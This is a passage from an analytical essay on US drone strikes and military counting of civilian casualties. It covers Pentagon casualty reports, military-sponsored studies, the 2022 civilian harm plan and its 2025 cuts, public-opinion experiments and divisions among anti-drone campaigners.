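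The Pentagon's definition of a civilian casualty leaves out people who have lost their protection by "engaging in hostilities". The administration has designated several drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations and calls the people killed on targeted boats "narcoterrorists". If everyone on a boat belongs to an enemy force, none of the dead counts as a civilian casualty. The Pentagon published no findings about anyone on the boats, and referred readers to its law of war manual for the meaning of "civilian".

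This reasoning has two weak points. First, under American law, such a designation mainly lets the government block a group's money and prosecute its supporters. It does not by itself create an armed conflict or make the group's members lawful targets. Second, Turse cites experts who call the attacks extrajudicial killings or murder. If they are right that there is no armed conflict, the law of war does not apply and the people on the boats were civilians.

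The administration's claim also depends on knowing who was on board. Representative Sara Jacobs, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, said defence officials had told her they did not need to identify the people on a boat before attacking it, only to show a connection to a designated cartel or one of its affiliates. The first attack, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people from a part of Venezuela known for human trafficking. Asked in a classified briefing whether trafficking victims could have been among them, an admiral on the Joint Staff said they could. Loucks concludes that the zero reflects how the government had categorised the dead before it attacked. This seems right, because officials could not have ruled out civilians by assessing each person if they did not know who the people were.

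The boat strikes closely resemble signature strikes. The unidentified dead would have counted as civilians under the presumption of civilian status that the ten human rights groups had demanded in 2013. ODNI took a small step towards such a presumption in 2016, when it included in its non-combatant range people it did not have sufficient grounds to call combatants. If the Pentagon had applied that practice to the boat strikes, it could hardly have reported zero.

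### What survived a change of president

The reporting clause of Executive Order 13732 lasted less than three years before Trump revoked it by executive order. Section 1057 has outlasted two changes of president because only Congress can repeal it. It required an administration hostile to disclosure to admit 153 deaths that it could otherwise have left unmentioned. It also preserved some information that AFRICOM no longer publishes. AFRICOM's quarterly reports recorded no new allegations in the first half of 2025 and then stopped, but the annual report under Section 1057 lists four for the whole year, all of which must have arrived after June.

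Trump removed the executive order's clause requiring regular publication but left other parts in force, including those that let agencies judge their own compliance. In its 2026 report, the Pentagon cites the order's clauses on precautions and investigations and states that all operations in 2025 were consistent with them.

The statute has its own weaknesses. Loucks notes that the Pentagon missed the deadline for each of the last three reports, delivering the one on 2023 in December 2024 and the one on 2024 in July 2025, and the law sets no penalty. The law also lets the Pentagon decide who was a civilian. The Pentagon may be reusing some of the text from year to year. The cost estimate on the cover of the 2026 report has the same date and reference number as the one on the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*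 (2025). That date, 4 April 2025, is earlier than all three Yemen strikes.

Congress can use the reports to question officials, or withhold money if the reports are late, as Loucks suggests. In August 2026 Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, cited the Yemen deaths when he demanded that Hegseth appear before Congress. His office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* (2026) also asks for a separate account of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which at least 175 people reportedly died, most of them children. The regular report covering that strike is due by 1 May 2027.

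## Studies made with the military's own records

Amnesty International's report on Somalia prompted US Africa Command to search files that Amnesty could not see. A few researchers could read such files because they worked for the military. Larry Lewis, who later advised the State Department, spent years studying civilian casualties for a Pentagon unit that draws lessons from American operations. Commanders could act on his findings quickly, but the military decided which questions he studied and how much the public could read.

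### The Joint Civilian Casualty Study

Lewis wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010 with Sarah Sewall, a Harvard human rights scholar who had been a Pentagon official in the 1990s. Duck of Minerva (2014), an academic blog, describes the study as work in support of General David Petraeus. Petraeus took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, in the summer of 2010 and wrote the study's foreword, according to Type Investigations (2013).

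Lewis later summarised this study and related ones in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). He wrote that reliable casualty figures for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, because ISAF first had to create reporting procedures and assign staff. Even researchers with full access to the military's records could therefore say little about the earlier years.

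Sewall and Lewis found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Troops or aircrews attacked people they had mistaken for fighters, such as men digging beside a road that military vehicles used. The American military had put much more effort into reducing collateral damage, in which an attack on real fighters also hits people nearby, than into preventing such mistakes. McNeal's figures for pre-planned strikes suggested the same weakness.

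The study also criticized ISAF's tactical directives, the commander's orders on when troops could use force. Type Investigations reports that ISAF issued them after three incidents that may have killed 300 or more civilians, and that Sewall and Lewis found them less effective than intended. Lewis writes in his summary that directives worked better when they addressed the actual causes of casualties, and that some had inadvertently taken away nonlethal options.

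His recommendations were specific enough for a general to turn into orders. He recommended that headquarters track civilian casualties from the start of a war, as they track their own losses. He also recommended that troops train on real cases, wait before firing when they safely can, and carry warning devices such as laser dazzlers. After a mistake, he said, officers should apologise and offer payment.

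By 2013 ISAF had a casualty tracking cell and a team working on prevention, and the Joint Staff had a working group that improved training before deployment. The studies were only partly responsible for these changes. Lewis dates the change to the aftermath of an attack at Bala Balouk in May 2009, more than a year before he and Sewall finished their study. But his unit produced a quick report on that attack the same year, so its analysts were involved early.

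Lewis concluded that these efforts reduced the civilian casualties ISAF caused, with no apparent harm to the mission or to the safety of its troops. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan civilian deaths caused by allied forces rise* (2010) reports that, by ISAF's own count, the civilian deaths it caused rose slightly between 2009 and 2010, while tens of thousands of extra troops arrived. Civilian deaths per soldier deployed probably fell, which would make both accounts true. But other organisations, including the UN, often counted more deaths than ISAF did.

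Academic researchers with military data gave commanders another practical reason for restraint, one that did not depend on any moral view about civilians. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) examined whether killing civilians led to more insurgent violence. According to Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says*, the researchers analysed 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes in Afghanistan over 15 months. Casualties caused by American and NATO forces preceded a large increase in attacks on those forces, though some of the increase may reflect districts where the war was getting worse anyway.

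### Drones compared with crewed aircraft

In his May 2013 speech, Obama said that conventional airpower was far less precise than drones and likely to kill more civilians. Less than four weeks later, the military published the summary of a classified study in which Lewis compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Drone strikes caused about the same number of civilian casualties "per incident" as strikes by crewed aircraft, but were roughly ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties "per engagement".

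The two results are compatible if an engagement is any attack and an incident is an attack that harmed civilians. Suppose crewed aircraft made 1,000 attacks and harmed civilians in ten of them, while drones made 100 attacks and also harmed civilians in ten. If each of those 20 attacks killed three civilians, both kinds of aircraft would have killed the same number per incident. But 10 per cent of drone attacks would have harmed civilians, against 1 per cent of attacks by crewed aircraft. These meanings of "engagement" and "incident" are the most natural ones, though the public summary defines neither term, as Geographical Imaginations (2013), the blog of the geographer Derek Gregory, pointed out.

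Gregory also pointed out that drones released only about 5 or 6 per cent of the weapons that aircraft used in Afghanistan that year, but that many attacks by crewed aircraft relied on drone video. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, for example, a drone crew watched the targets and other aircraft fired. A comparison that classifies attacks by which aircraft fired would count such a case against crewed aircraft, even if the drone crew made the mistake.

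The two kinds of aircraft may also have flown different missions. If commanders sent drones after suspects in villages and jets to support troops in open country, drones would look worse for reasons unrelated to the aircraft or their crews. Lewis may have adjusted for this, but the details are in the classified text. He did not have comparable records for Pakistan, so he relied on public reports. He suggested a separate study of strikes outside declared war zones.

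Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, then head of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), wrote in a military journal that year that one cause was how little training drone operators and analysts had received in avoiding harm to civilians. More training would take time away from missions, but the Air Force could provide it without changing its legal doctrine or giving up drones.

Gregory suspected that hours of high-resolution video make a drone crew feel close to the American troops they are protecting, so that almost anything nearby Afghans do starts to look hostile. If he is right, the sharper images that Lewis recommended elsewhere would not help much. Lewis's explanation is easier to act on, but the public summary doesn't show which of the two problems matters more.

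Researchers without access to the military's records could not settle the question either. Zenko and Wolf later tried their own comparison in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* and acknowledged that neither the government nor private groups had wholly reliable data. Lewis's finding is therefore still the best evidence against Obama's claim, although it covers one year of one war and nobody outside the government can check it.

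### What the researchers could not ask

Lewis accepted the military's purpose in return for access. His summary discusses reducing civilian casualties "while maintaining mission effectiveness". He did not ask whether a particular war was just, whether a target deserved to die, or whether drones made presidents more willing to use force. He recommended paying victims because the payments had "strategic advantages", and noted that a state using force lawfully owes victims nothing. Most of the philosophers would have found this approach far too narrow.

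Even so, he was sometimes blunt about government claims. His 2014 report, which Duck of Minerva praises as balanced, examined how institutional culture and estimation methods made official casualty figures lower than those of non-governmental organisations. That analysis was available to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence two years later, when it attributed the gap mainly to its own better information.

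Researchers also kept their access to the military. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) was written for a Pentagon policy office 14 years after the joint study. But the military did not always retain what it had been told. Lewis found that lessons from checkpoints in Iraq had not reached Afghanistan, and that those from air operations in Afghanistan had not reached NATO forces in Libya. In 2013 he asked the military to make someone permanently responsible for work on civilian harm. Congress required a senior civilian official for this work in 2018, but the military had no dedicated centre until 2023.

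### The Kabul strike and the casualty files

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family, seven of them children. The military believed it had hit an Islamic State operative preparing to attack the airport. According to World Politics Review's *The U.S. Military Confronts the Darker Side of Drone Strikes*, the military at first acknowledged perhaps three civilian deaths.

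The *New York Times* reconstructed the day of the driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, from security camera footage and interviews. Ahmadi worked for an international aid organisation and was on his way home. The containers that the drone crew had watched him load held water. A week after the newspaper published this, the Pentagon admitted the strike was a mistake.

The reporters succeeded without military records because the strike took place in a capital city, where there were cameras, journalists, and colleagues who could vouch for the dead man. Strikes in rural Yemen or Somalia rarely leave so much evidence.

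In December the newspaper published an investigation by Azmat Khan that did use military records. She had obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties through the Freedom of Information Act. She also visited bombed sites in Iraq and Syria and interviewed survivors. Unlike Lewis, she could publish what she found in the files. She could also compare the survivors' accounts with what the military had written about the same attack, which most human rights investigators could not do.

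On 27 January 2022, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered his department to draw up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. World Politics Review traces the plan to the Kabul strike. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* attributes it to reporting on strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to demands from civil society. The timing supports both accounts, but Congress had already required a policy on civilian casualties in 2018, and Pentagon officials began drafting one in January 2020. The scandals probably sped up a slow process and made it more ambitious.

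*Civilian Harm* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, traces most of the plan's content to nine earlier studies by the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the military, and by various military offices and inspectors general. None of the nine came from a philosopher or a human rights group. The plan took up 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). The earliest study dates from April 2013, the same month as Lewis's summary, and is very likely that paper.

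Non-governmental organisations did try to influence the details. A month before the plan came out, InterAction (2022), an alliance of aid organisations, asked that the new centre oversee the military's policies on civilian harm and see all the government's intelligence on the subject, including the CIA's. The Department of Defense did not include oversight among the centre's three main functions, which were supporting commands, helping with policy and doctrine, and doing research.

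The plan combined what Heupel and colleagues call coercion and strategic learning. Public shaming led Austin to act in January 2022, and most of what he ordered came from the military's own studies.

### What the plan created

Austin released the plan on 25 August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was to complete by the end of September 2025. Unlike the presidential rules for strikes outside war zones, it covered everything the military did, though not the CIA's operations.

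The main parts corresponded to weaknesses that Lewis and others had found:

- Civilian environment teams at the regional commands would map where people lived and which services they depended on, before planners chose targets.
- "Red teams" would challenge the evidence that a target was what the planners thought it was.
- Assessment cells would examine reports of civilian harm and look for patterns.
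- A shared database would hold the results, so that one command could learn from another's mistakes.
- A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff, do research and advise the commands.

The Army opened the centre in April 2023 with five people. Congress had required it in that year's defence act. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, the policy on civilian harm that Congress had demanded five years before. Joint Special Operations Command, which had run the military's drone campaigns in Yemen and Somalia, developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals.

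By the end of 2024 the department had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to CIVIC research cited by Just Security. The whole effort was cheap by military standards. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) puts the cost at about $80 million a year, including $7 million for the centre.

### Whether it reduced harm

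Nobody measured whether the plan saved lives while it ran. In March 2024 GAO found that some Pentagon officials did not know what would count as improvement. It recommended setting performance goals and measures, and the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. CIVIC (2024) studied how the Pentagon was carrying out the plan and called it an "unprecedented commitment", which is a judgement about policy rather than results.

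Casualty figures cannot show whether the plan reduced civilian deaths. Marine Corps Times (2024) reports that the Pentagon counted no civilian deaths from its operations in 2022. But at the end of that year the plan was four months old, its centre did not yet exist, and American forces were fighting much less than in the previous decade.

The inspector general assessed progress on the actions but did not assess their effects. In February 2025 the department had "mostly completed" six or seven of the objectives (his report gives both numbers) and partly completed the rest. The label is generous, because an objective qualified if more than half of its actions were mostly complete, and an action could qualify if most of the responsible offices were on schedule. The inspector general also found slow hiring, vague instructions from the senior committee in charge, and a database that test users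 could not yet use.

Madison Hunke of CIVIC told Turse that the centre had "minimal time to show value" before the cuts (*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). That is fair, but the Pentagon had also refused to set measures of success, so the programme's supporters had little evidence when a new defence secretary questioned it.

### The cuts of 2025

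In February 2025, soon after Hegseth took office, the acting head of the Pentagon's policy office and the Army's leadership each proposed closing the centre or severely cutting it. *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*, by Ismay and Khan, reports that staff learned in March that the centre and the policy office for civilian harm would close. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre.

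Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision by April 2026, but much of the programme disappeared anyway. Offices expected to lose it, so they reassigned staff and stopped spending money on it.

| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff across the military | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Staff at Central Command | 16 | 1 |
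| Senior steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings from December 2024 to at least September 2025 |
| Shared database | Due in October 2025 | Army stopped the funding |
| Red-team training | First course in 2023 | Army stopped funding instructors |

The figures for the centre come from Turse, the other staff numbers from Defense One, and the last three rows from the Department of Defense Inspector General. Estimates of the original staff vary. Fadel and Bowman (2026) give a figure of more than 150 in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. Turse also reports that the centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

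Officials gave several reasons. Hegseth said lawyers and bureaucrats had tied soldiers' hands, and told assembled generals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army called the programme redundant. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote that the centre and the policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". Hegseth's complaint about rules of engagement does not fit the programme well, because its staff advised on strikes and did not decide when troops could fire.

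The clearest effect was on investigations. In May 2026 a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, whether his staff had looked into public reports of strikes on nearly 40 hospitals and schools. He said they had not. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports and could attribute only one attack, on the school in Minab, to American forces. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned database could have helped verify such reports.

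It is harder to say whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the school. According to early accounts of the investigation, outdated intelligence caused the strike, and the civilian environment teams existed partly to catch that kind of error. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports officials' view that the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the previous year. But 16 people could not have checked every target in a campaign of thousands of strikes, and nobody has shown that they would have checked the school.

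### What the law still requires

Two statutes remained in force after the cuts. The first requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The policy must give the public a way to report casualties and provide for regular contact with non-governmental organisations. The second requires the defence secretary to operate the centre and lists nine purposes for it.

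Colby argued in December 2025 that the department was obeying both, because it had appointed the official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law gives the official and the centre specific tasks, and that the department lacked many of the people and tools to perform them. He asked for a plan to comply, which Colby thought unnecessary.

The inspector general seems to have the better reading, since listing duties would be pointless if an office with nobody to perform them met the requirement. But he can only make recommendations. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on harm assessments, told Turse that the department kept the centre open mainly so it could say it was following the law. The Intercept quotes the centre's former chief of assessments as calling even the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

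Congress provided $11.6 million for the programme for 2026 after the Pentagon had tried to cut the funding, although a 2024 study had estimated that it needed $72.8 million. Crow and Warren (2026) and other lawmakers asked in a letter to Hegseth how the Pentagon had spent the money.

### The commanders' defence of the programme

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the military's top commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office near Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, the mildest option, according to a memo described by Defense One. The other two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. Defense One slightly overstates the memo when it reports that every commander rebuffed the idea of cuts.

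Central Command wrote that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and that losing it would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Lewis, whose former clients included the command, had made the same argument earlier. Megan Rose, one of the reporters who saw the poll, told NPR that the commanders also cited a moral interest in protecting civilians.

Heupel and colleagues see signs of moral persuasion when people give moral reasons in private deliberations and when they support a rule after outside pressure has gone. The commanders did both, even though agreeing with Hegseth would have been safer. Hegseth was unlikely to accept any argument not based on lethality, so their emphasis on it does not prove that they cared mainly about military advantage. Whatever their motive, they had come to see protecting civilians as part of their job. They had little power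 to act on this because the defence secretary controlled the staff and the money.

In April 2026, after the strike on the school, Colby proposed a partial revival with about 70 full-time staff. The centre would move from the Army, which no longer wanted it, to the Joint Staff. A defence official told Defense One that the programme would be "dead" without the commanders. The proposal would restore roughly the 35 per cent that nine of the commanders had chosen a year earlier. According to Fadel and Bowman, Hegseth had not signed it as of 31 August.

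## Public opinion, campaigns and the acceptance of targeted killing

Most Americans supported drone strikes even in 2012 and 2013, when much of the main criticism appeared. If the public had turned against the strikes, any administration would have had a reason to restrict them, whatever officials thought of the critics' arguments. Voters can remove a president, whereas the commanders who defended the Pentagon's civilian protection programme could not overrule Hegseth.

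### What the polls measured

Pew Research Center's *Continued Support for U.S. Drone Strikes* (2013) found that 56 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and 26 per cent disapproved. Approval had been 55 per cent the previous July. Between the two polls, researchers at Stanford and New York University published their interviews from North Waziristan and Zenko published his proposals, with no visible effect on the national figure.

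A month later, *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad* (Davis and Newport, 2013) reported a Gallup poll of 1,020 adults, taken after a 13-hour speech in which Senator Rand Paul demanded to know whether the president could kill an American on American soil. Even so, only 49 per cent said they were following news about drones closely, compared with an average of 61 per cent for other news stories Gallup had asked about. Those who did follow it closely were more likely to support the strikes, partly because the others more often had no opinion.

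Common Dreams' *Poll Reveals Widespread Support for US Drone Program 'That Doesn't Exist'* (2015) describes an Associated Press poll taken in April 2015, soon after Obama admitted that a strike had killed two hostages. Six in ten respondents still supported using drones against terrorists, and 13 per cent were opposed.

| Poll | Target of the strike | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2013 | Suspected terrorists in other countries | 65% |
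| Gallup, March 2013 | US citizens abroad who are suspected terrorists | 41% |
| Gallup, March 2013 | Suspected terrorists living in the US | 25% |
| Gallup, March 2013 | US citizens in the US who are suspected terrorists | 13% |
| Associated Press, April 2015 | Terrorists in general | About 60% |
| Associated Press, April 2015 | A US citizen abroad who has "joined a terror organization" | Nearly 75% |

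The two polls gave very different results for American citizens abroad. Gallup asked about suspects, while the Associated Press described someone who had already joined a terrorist group. Opinion may have hardened in the two years between the polls, but the gap suggests that many people had no fixed view and were responding to how the question described the target.

Pakistanis were far more hostile. Pew Research Center found in 2012 that only 17 per cent favoured American strikes on extremist leaders even if Pakistan's government took part. Of those who had heard of the strikes, 97 per cent called them a bad thing and 94 per cent thought they killed too many innocent people. Fair objected in *You Say Pakistanis Hate Drone War* that commentators were drawing conclusions about the whole country from a minority of respondents, since only 35 per cent of the 2010 sample said they knew about the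 programme. That criticism of the early polls was valid, but awareness later grew. Dawn reported that by 2014, 66 per cent of Pakistanis disapproved of the strikes and 3 per cent approved. Respondents in 39 of the 44 countries surveyed that year opposed them.

Pakistani opinion may have influenced American policy more than American opinion did. It made the strikes politically damaging for Pakistan's government, and the White House reviewed the campaign in 2011 after diplomats and officers complained that it was harming relations with Pakistan. American voters put no comparable pressure on their own government.

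### Whether criticism lowered support

Most pollsters asked about terrorists and did not mention bystanders. Sarah Kreps, one of the scholars behind the moral hazard argument, tested how much this mattered by asking randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. She described the results on the political science site Good Authority in 2014. With the standard wording, about 52 per cent supported the strikes. When the question raised doubts about whether the dead were combatants, or mentioned harm to civilians, support fell to between 27 and 29 per cent. Raising doubts about whether domestic or international law authorised the strikes had no statistically significant effect.

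A critic writing in Just Security objected that 59 per cent of the sample were Democrats and 25 per cent Republicans, whereas Pew had found 48 and 39 per cent in the population. This imbalance probably made little difference. If each party had supported strikes at the rates Gallup found, the surplus of Democrats would have lowered overall support by only about three points. In a reply in Just Security, Kreps and her colleague Geoffrey Wallace explained that they had reweighted the results to match Pew's figures and become more confident that the effects were robust.

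The critic also thought the wording of the questions encouraged answers hostile to drones. It probably did, but a question that mentions only terrorists encourages support. The experiment is good evidence that support depended on people not thinking about civilian deaths, but it doesn't show what Americans "really" thought.

Kreps and Wallace (2016), in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, came closer to testing what campaigners do. In September 2013 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults (2,394 people, according to Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*). Some respondents read no argument. The rest read one from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the UN or a human rights group such as Human Rights Watch. Each argument addressed whether the strikes were militarily effective,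 respected other countries' sovereignty, or protected civilians. The Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes, and the other two always criticised them.

*International law and US public support for drone strikes*, published by OpenGlobalRights, reports that criticism based on sovereignty or civilian protection lowered approval by 6 to 8 points. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half that effect, and the government's arguments had little. A fall of 6 to 8 points would reduce Pew's 56 per cent approval to about half but leave Gallup's 65 per cent a clear majority.

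Legal criticism could therefore lower support, at least when people were questioned within minutes of reading it. Outside the experiment, people also hear the government's reply, and they forget what they have read. The experiment also does not separate law from morality, because someone who reads that the strikes do too little to protect civilians may object to the deaths without caring about international law. openDemocracy's *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law* raised this problem and added that respondents were not asked to compare drones with other options.

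In surveys cited in a study of strikes and elections, Americans were about twice as likely to support drone strikes as strikes by piloted aircraft. Walsh ran several experiments on moral hazard in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* and found that drones had important but nuanced effects on support for using force.

The speaker also mattered. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* reports an experiment on Trump supporters. Hearing that military leaders opposed such airstrikes increased participants' opposition by 12 per cent, while citing American human rights organisations increased it by 4 per cent. The commanders who defended the civilian protection programme, though they made their case in an internal memo, would have been better advocates to these voters than Amnesty.

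### Testing the philosophers' arguments

Enemark and others had argued that killing without risk lacks the courage that gives soldiers their moral standing. Paul Lushenko (2022), in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, tested whether ordinary people judge strikes this way. His survey experiment, run in March 2021, varied a strike's purpose and the controls against civilian casualties. A "tactical" strike supported troops in a declared war zone, and a "strategic" one served a government's wider aims, usually by killing leaders elsewhere. The controls were either the attacking country's own or international.

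Lushenko found that people combined concerns about soldiers' courage, soldiers' safety and civilians, and that the mix depended on how a country used its drones. International control made strikes seem more legitimate. He concluded that experts who condemn drones for lacking courage are relying on their own intuitions rather than evidence about the public. This suggests that Enemark's argument would have been a poor basis for a campaign, though it doesn't refute him, since he was not making a claim about public opinion.

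Lushenko and Shyam Raman later published a book using the same approach, with 914 American and 909 French respondents. Each respondent read about a strike by an unnamed "Country X" in one of eight scenarios or a control version, and rated its legitimacy from 1 to 10. Americans thought a strike that killed civilians was more legitimate if it was under international constraints. The French preferred such constraints whether or not civilians died. Hanchett (2022) reported in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* that Lushenko, Raman and Kreps had already found that UN approval increased public support.

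In *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, a 2025 review of the book, Chapa called the comparison of the two countries its strongest contribution but criticised the survey's wording. Respondents learned about Country X's procedures and a particular strike, then rated the strike's "legitimacy", which the instructions defined as how right or wrong it was. Someone who approved of the procedures but thought this strike was wrong had no clear way to answer. The criticism is serious because critics of humane warfare worry that people who approve of the procedures will come to accept the killing.

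### Strikes before elections

If the strikes were popular, a president might gain from ordering them. Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Drones*, checked whether American drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen became more common before presidential and midterm elections. Their main result is an increase of 35 percentage points in the last five weeks of campaigns under Obama.

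The 35-point estimate refers to the chance that a week had at least one drone strike, not to the number of strikes, so a week with one strike counts the same as a week with ten. It is the difference from the chance the model predicted for those weeks, given the time of year, the economy, recent strikes and terrorist attacks. It cannot be added to the average chance across Obama's presidency, which was 76 per cent, because the total would be an impossible 111 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 61 points. Obama was in office for only four such elections, which gives about 20 pre-election weeks.

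Alfano and colleagues ran several checks to rule out coincidence and found no similar rise in strikes by piloted aircraft, in drone strikes the United States never confirmed, or in drone strikes under Trump. They also used cloud cover as a test, since drones struck less often under heavy cloud. When the skies were unusually cloudy before an election, strikes became more likely in the weeks after it, possibly because crews were carrying out postponed strikes. Cloud over three of the countries also made a strike in the fourth more likely, but only before elections.

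The backlog test relies on the military's 60-day limit for carrying out an approved strike. But the CIA, which ran the campaign in Pakistan, may not have had the same limit, and Pakistan had the most strikes in the data. The placebo checks are more convincing, since most military reasons for an autumn surge should have affected piloted aircraft too. The timing is consistent with a president who knew the strikes were popular, but it does not establish what Obama intended.

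Strikes that killed fewer than 20 people and strikes without reported civilian deaths increased, but larger strikes and those that killed civilians did not measurably increase. This fits Kreps's finding that support fell sharply when people thought about civilians. Public opinion may therefore have encouraged Obama both to carry out strikes and to avoid killing bystanders, which would have supported the near certainty standard.

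### Why no united campaign formed

Campaigners might have moved opinion further with one simple demand, but they never agreed on one. *Targeting Drones*, Nylen's doctoral dissertation (2021), examines why. Nylen collected 300 campaign documents and interviewed 38 people, including staff of large international organisations, American peace activists and activists in Pakistan.

The largest human rights groups wanted states to use drones lawfully. A Human Rights Watch official told Nylen, "I don't have a problem with the weapon itself", but objected to killing people for being on a list. Smaller peace groups such as Drone Wars UK wanted a ban because they thought drones made governments more willing to use force. Some disarmament organisations hoped to repeat the successful campaign against landmines, while others thought that banning a relatively precise weapon might expose civilians to larger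 bombs.

Many of the Pakistani activists found both positions too narrow. They saw drones as part of a longer history that included colonial rule, displacement and possible complicity by their own government. Some were reluctant to work with organisations from the countries responsible for the strikes. Nylen calls this "inverse vetting", in which weaker groups decide whether to lend their legitimacy to stronger ones. Competition for money does not seem to explain the divisions, since activists told her the Open Society Foundations had funded drone work so broadly that they did not feel they were competing.

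The disagreement hindered the groups' response in January 2020, when an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. The United States had never before used a drone to kill an official of a government with which it was not at war. A communications specialist who coordinated the groups tried to get a joint statement out immediately. Some groups wanted to call the strike illegal, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International were reluctant to do so. They also did not accept others' suggestion to reissue old statements. More than a month passed without a joint statement.

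Nylen's account of the episode comes mainly from this one frustrated coordinator. The two large groups were understandably cautious, because they depend on a reputation for legal accuracy and the government had released few facts. But reporters wanted comments that week, and the specialist eventually advised groups to issue their own statements instead of waiting.

The European Forum on Armed Drones, a coalition of 29 groups, dealt with the problem by letting members decline to sign particular statements. Its founders chose not to make it a campaign for a single goal. The peace groups told Nylen they felt included, and one said the forum had started to take seriously the argument that drones lower the threshold for war. Even so, the forum's common programme stayed closer to lawful use than to a ban.

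In the United States the two camps sometimes did not talk to each other. In October 2019 activists dressed in white lay under a model Predator on the pavement outside the UN headquarters in New York to demand an end to the manufacture of drones. Other campaigners were inside that day lobbying diplomats about drones, and the two groups had not coordinated.

Nylen did not try to measure whether disunity made the campaign fail, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. Ten human rights groups agreed on detailed demands in April 2013, and later rules partly met several of them. The groups already wanted drones to be used lawfully, so they could agree on demands without deciding whether drones should be banned. They also used the arguments about law and civilians that worked best in Kreps and Wallace's experiment. A larger coalition would have had more supporters but perhaps a vaguer message.

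Supporters of a ban thought that this sort of success meant compromising. One disarmament activist told Nylen that asking for transparency meant saying "can you do it a little more nicely?" and felt like "giving in a bit". Campaigners on the other side replied that demanding a ban ended the conversation with politicians. Both were partly right. The groups that officials met privately were the ones that asked for lawful use, and those meetings were about better rules for killing people.

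### The charge that critics made killing acceptable

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, developed the activist's complaint into a general argument in *Humane* (2021). He argues that after the torture scandals of the Bush years, lawyers and human rights groups concentrated on how the United States treated prisoners and civilians, and paid less attention to whether it should be at war. Obama could then answer their objections while continuing to fight, by ending torture, withdrawing large numbers of troops and relying on drones and special forces. Because this kind of war produced fewer scandals and fewer American deaths, it could continue indefinitely.

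Moyn draws on Tolstoy's worry that making war less horrible may also make it easier to tolerate. He thinks reformers neglected the older goal of peace, but he does not recommend crueller wars. One of his examples is Michael Ratner, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights who helped prisoners at Guantánamo win access to the courts. Moyn argues that such victories helped make an endless war look lawful.

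Two of Ratner's former colleagues, Joseph Margulies and Baher Azmy, objected strongly in "The Humanity of Michael Ratner, The Fabrications of Samuel Moyn" (2021). They pointed out that Ratner had opposed American wars for decades, including in court. This weakens Moyn's claim that lawyers had to choose between opposing a war and opposing its abuses. Ratner's lawsuits against the wars had failed, so dropping the Guantánamo case would probably have left the prisoners worse off without shortening the war.

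Brutality does not reliably end wars either. American forces killed enormous numbers of civilians in Vietnam and fought there for years. Opposition at home grew as American soldiers died and young men faced conscription, and drones remove that pressure. A drone campaign might therefore last because no Americans are dying, as Kreps and Kaag argue, and not because human rights groups made it more humane. Moyn's argument holds only if making the campaign more humane helped prolong it beyond the effect of avoiding American deaths.

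Lushenko's experiment offers some support for this. When a country used drones to support troops and accepted international control, respondents could absolve it of blame for the civilians it killed. But they were judging single strikes, not a long campaign. The United States never accepted such control, so the finding shows how legitimation could work but not that American rules had that effect.

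### Half-secrecy and normalisation

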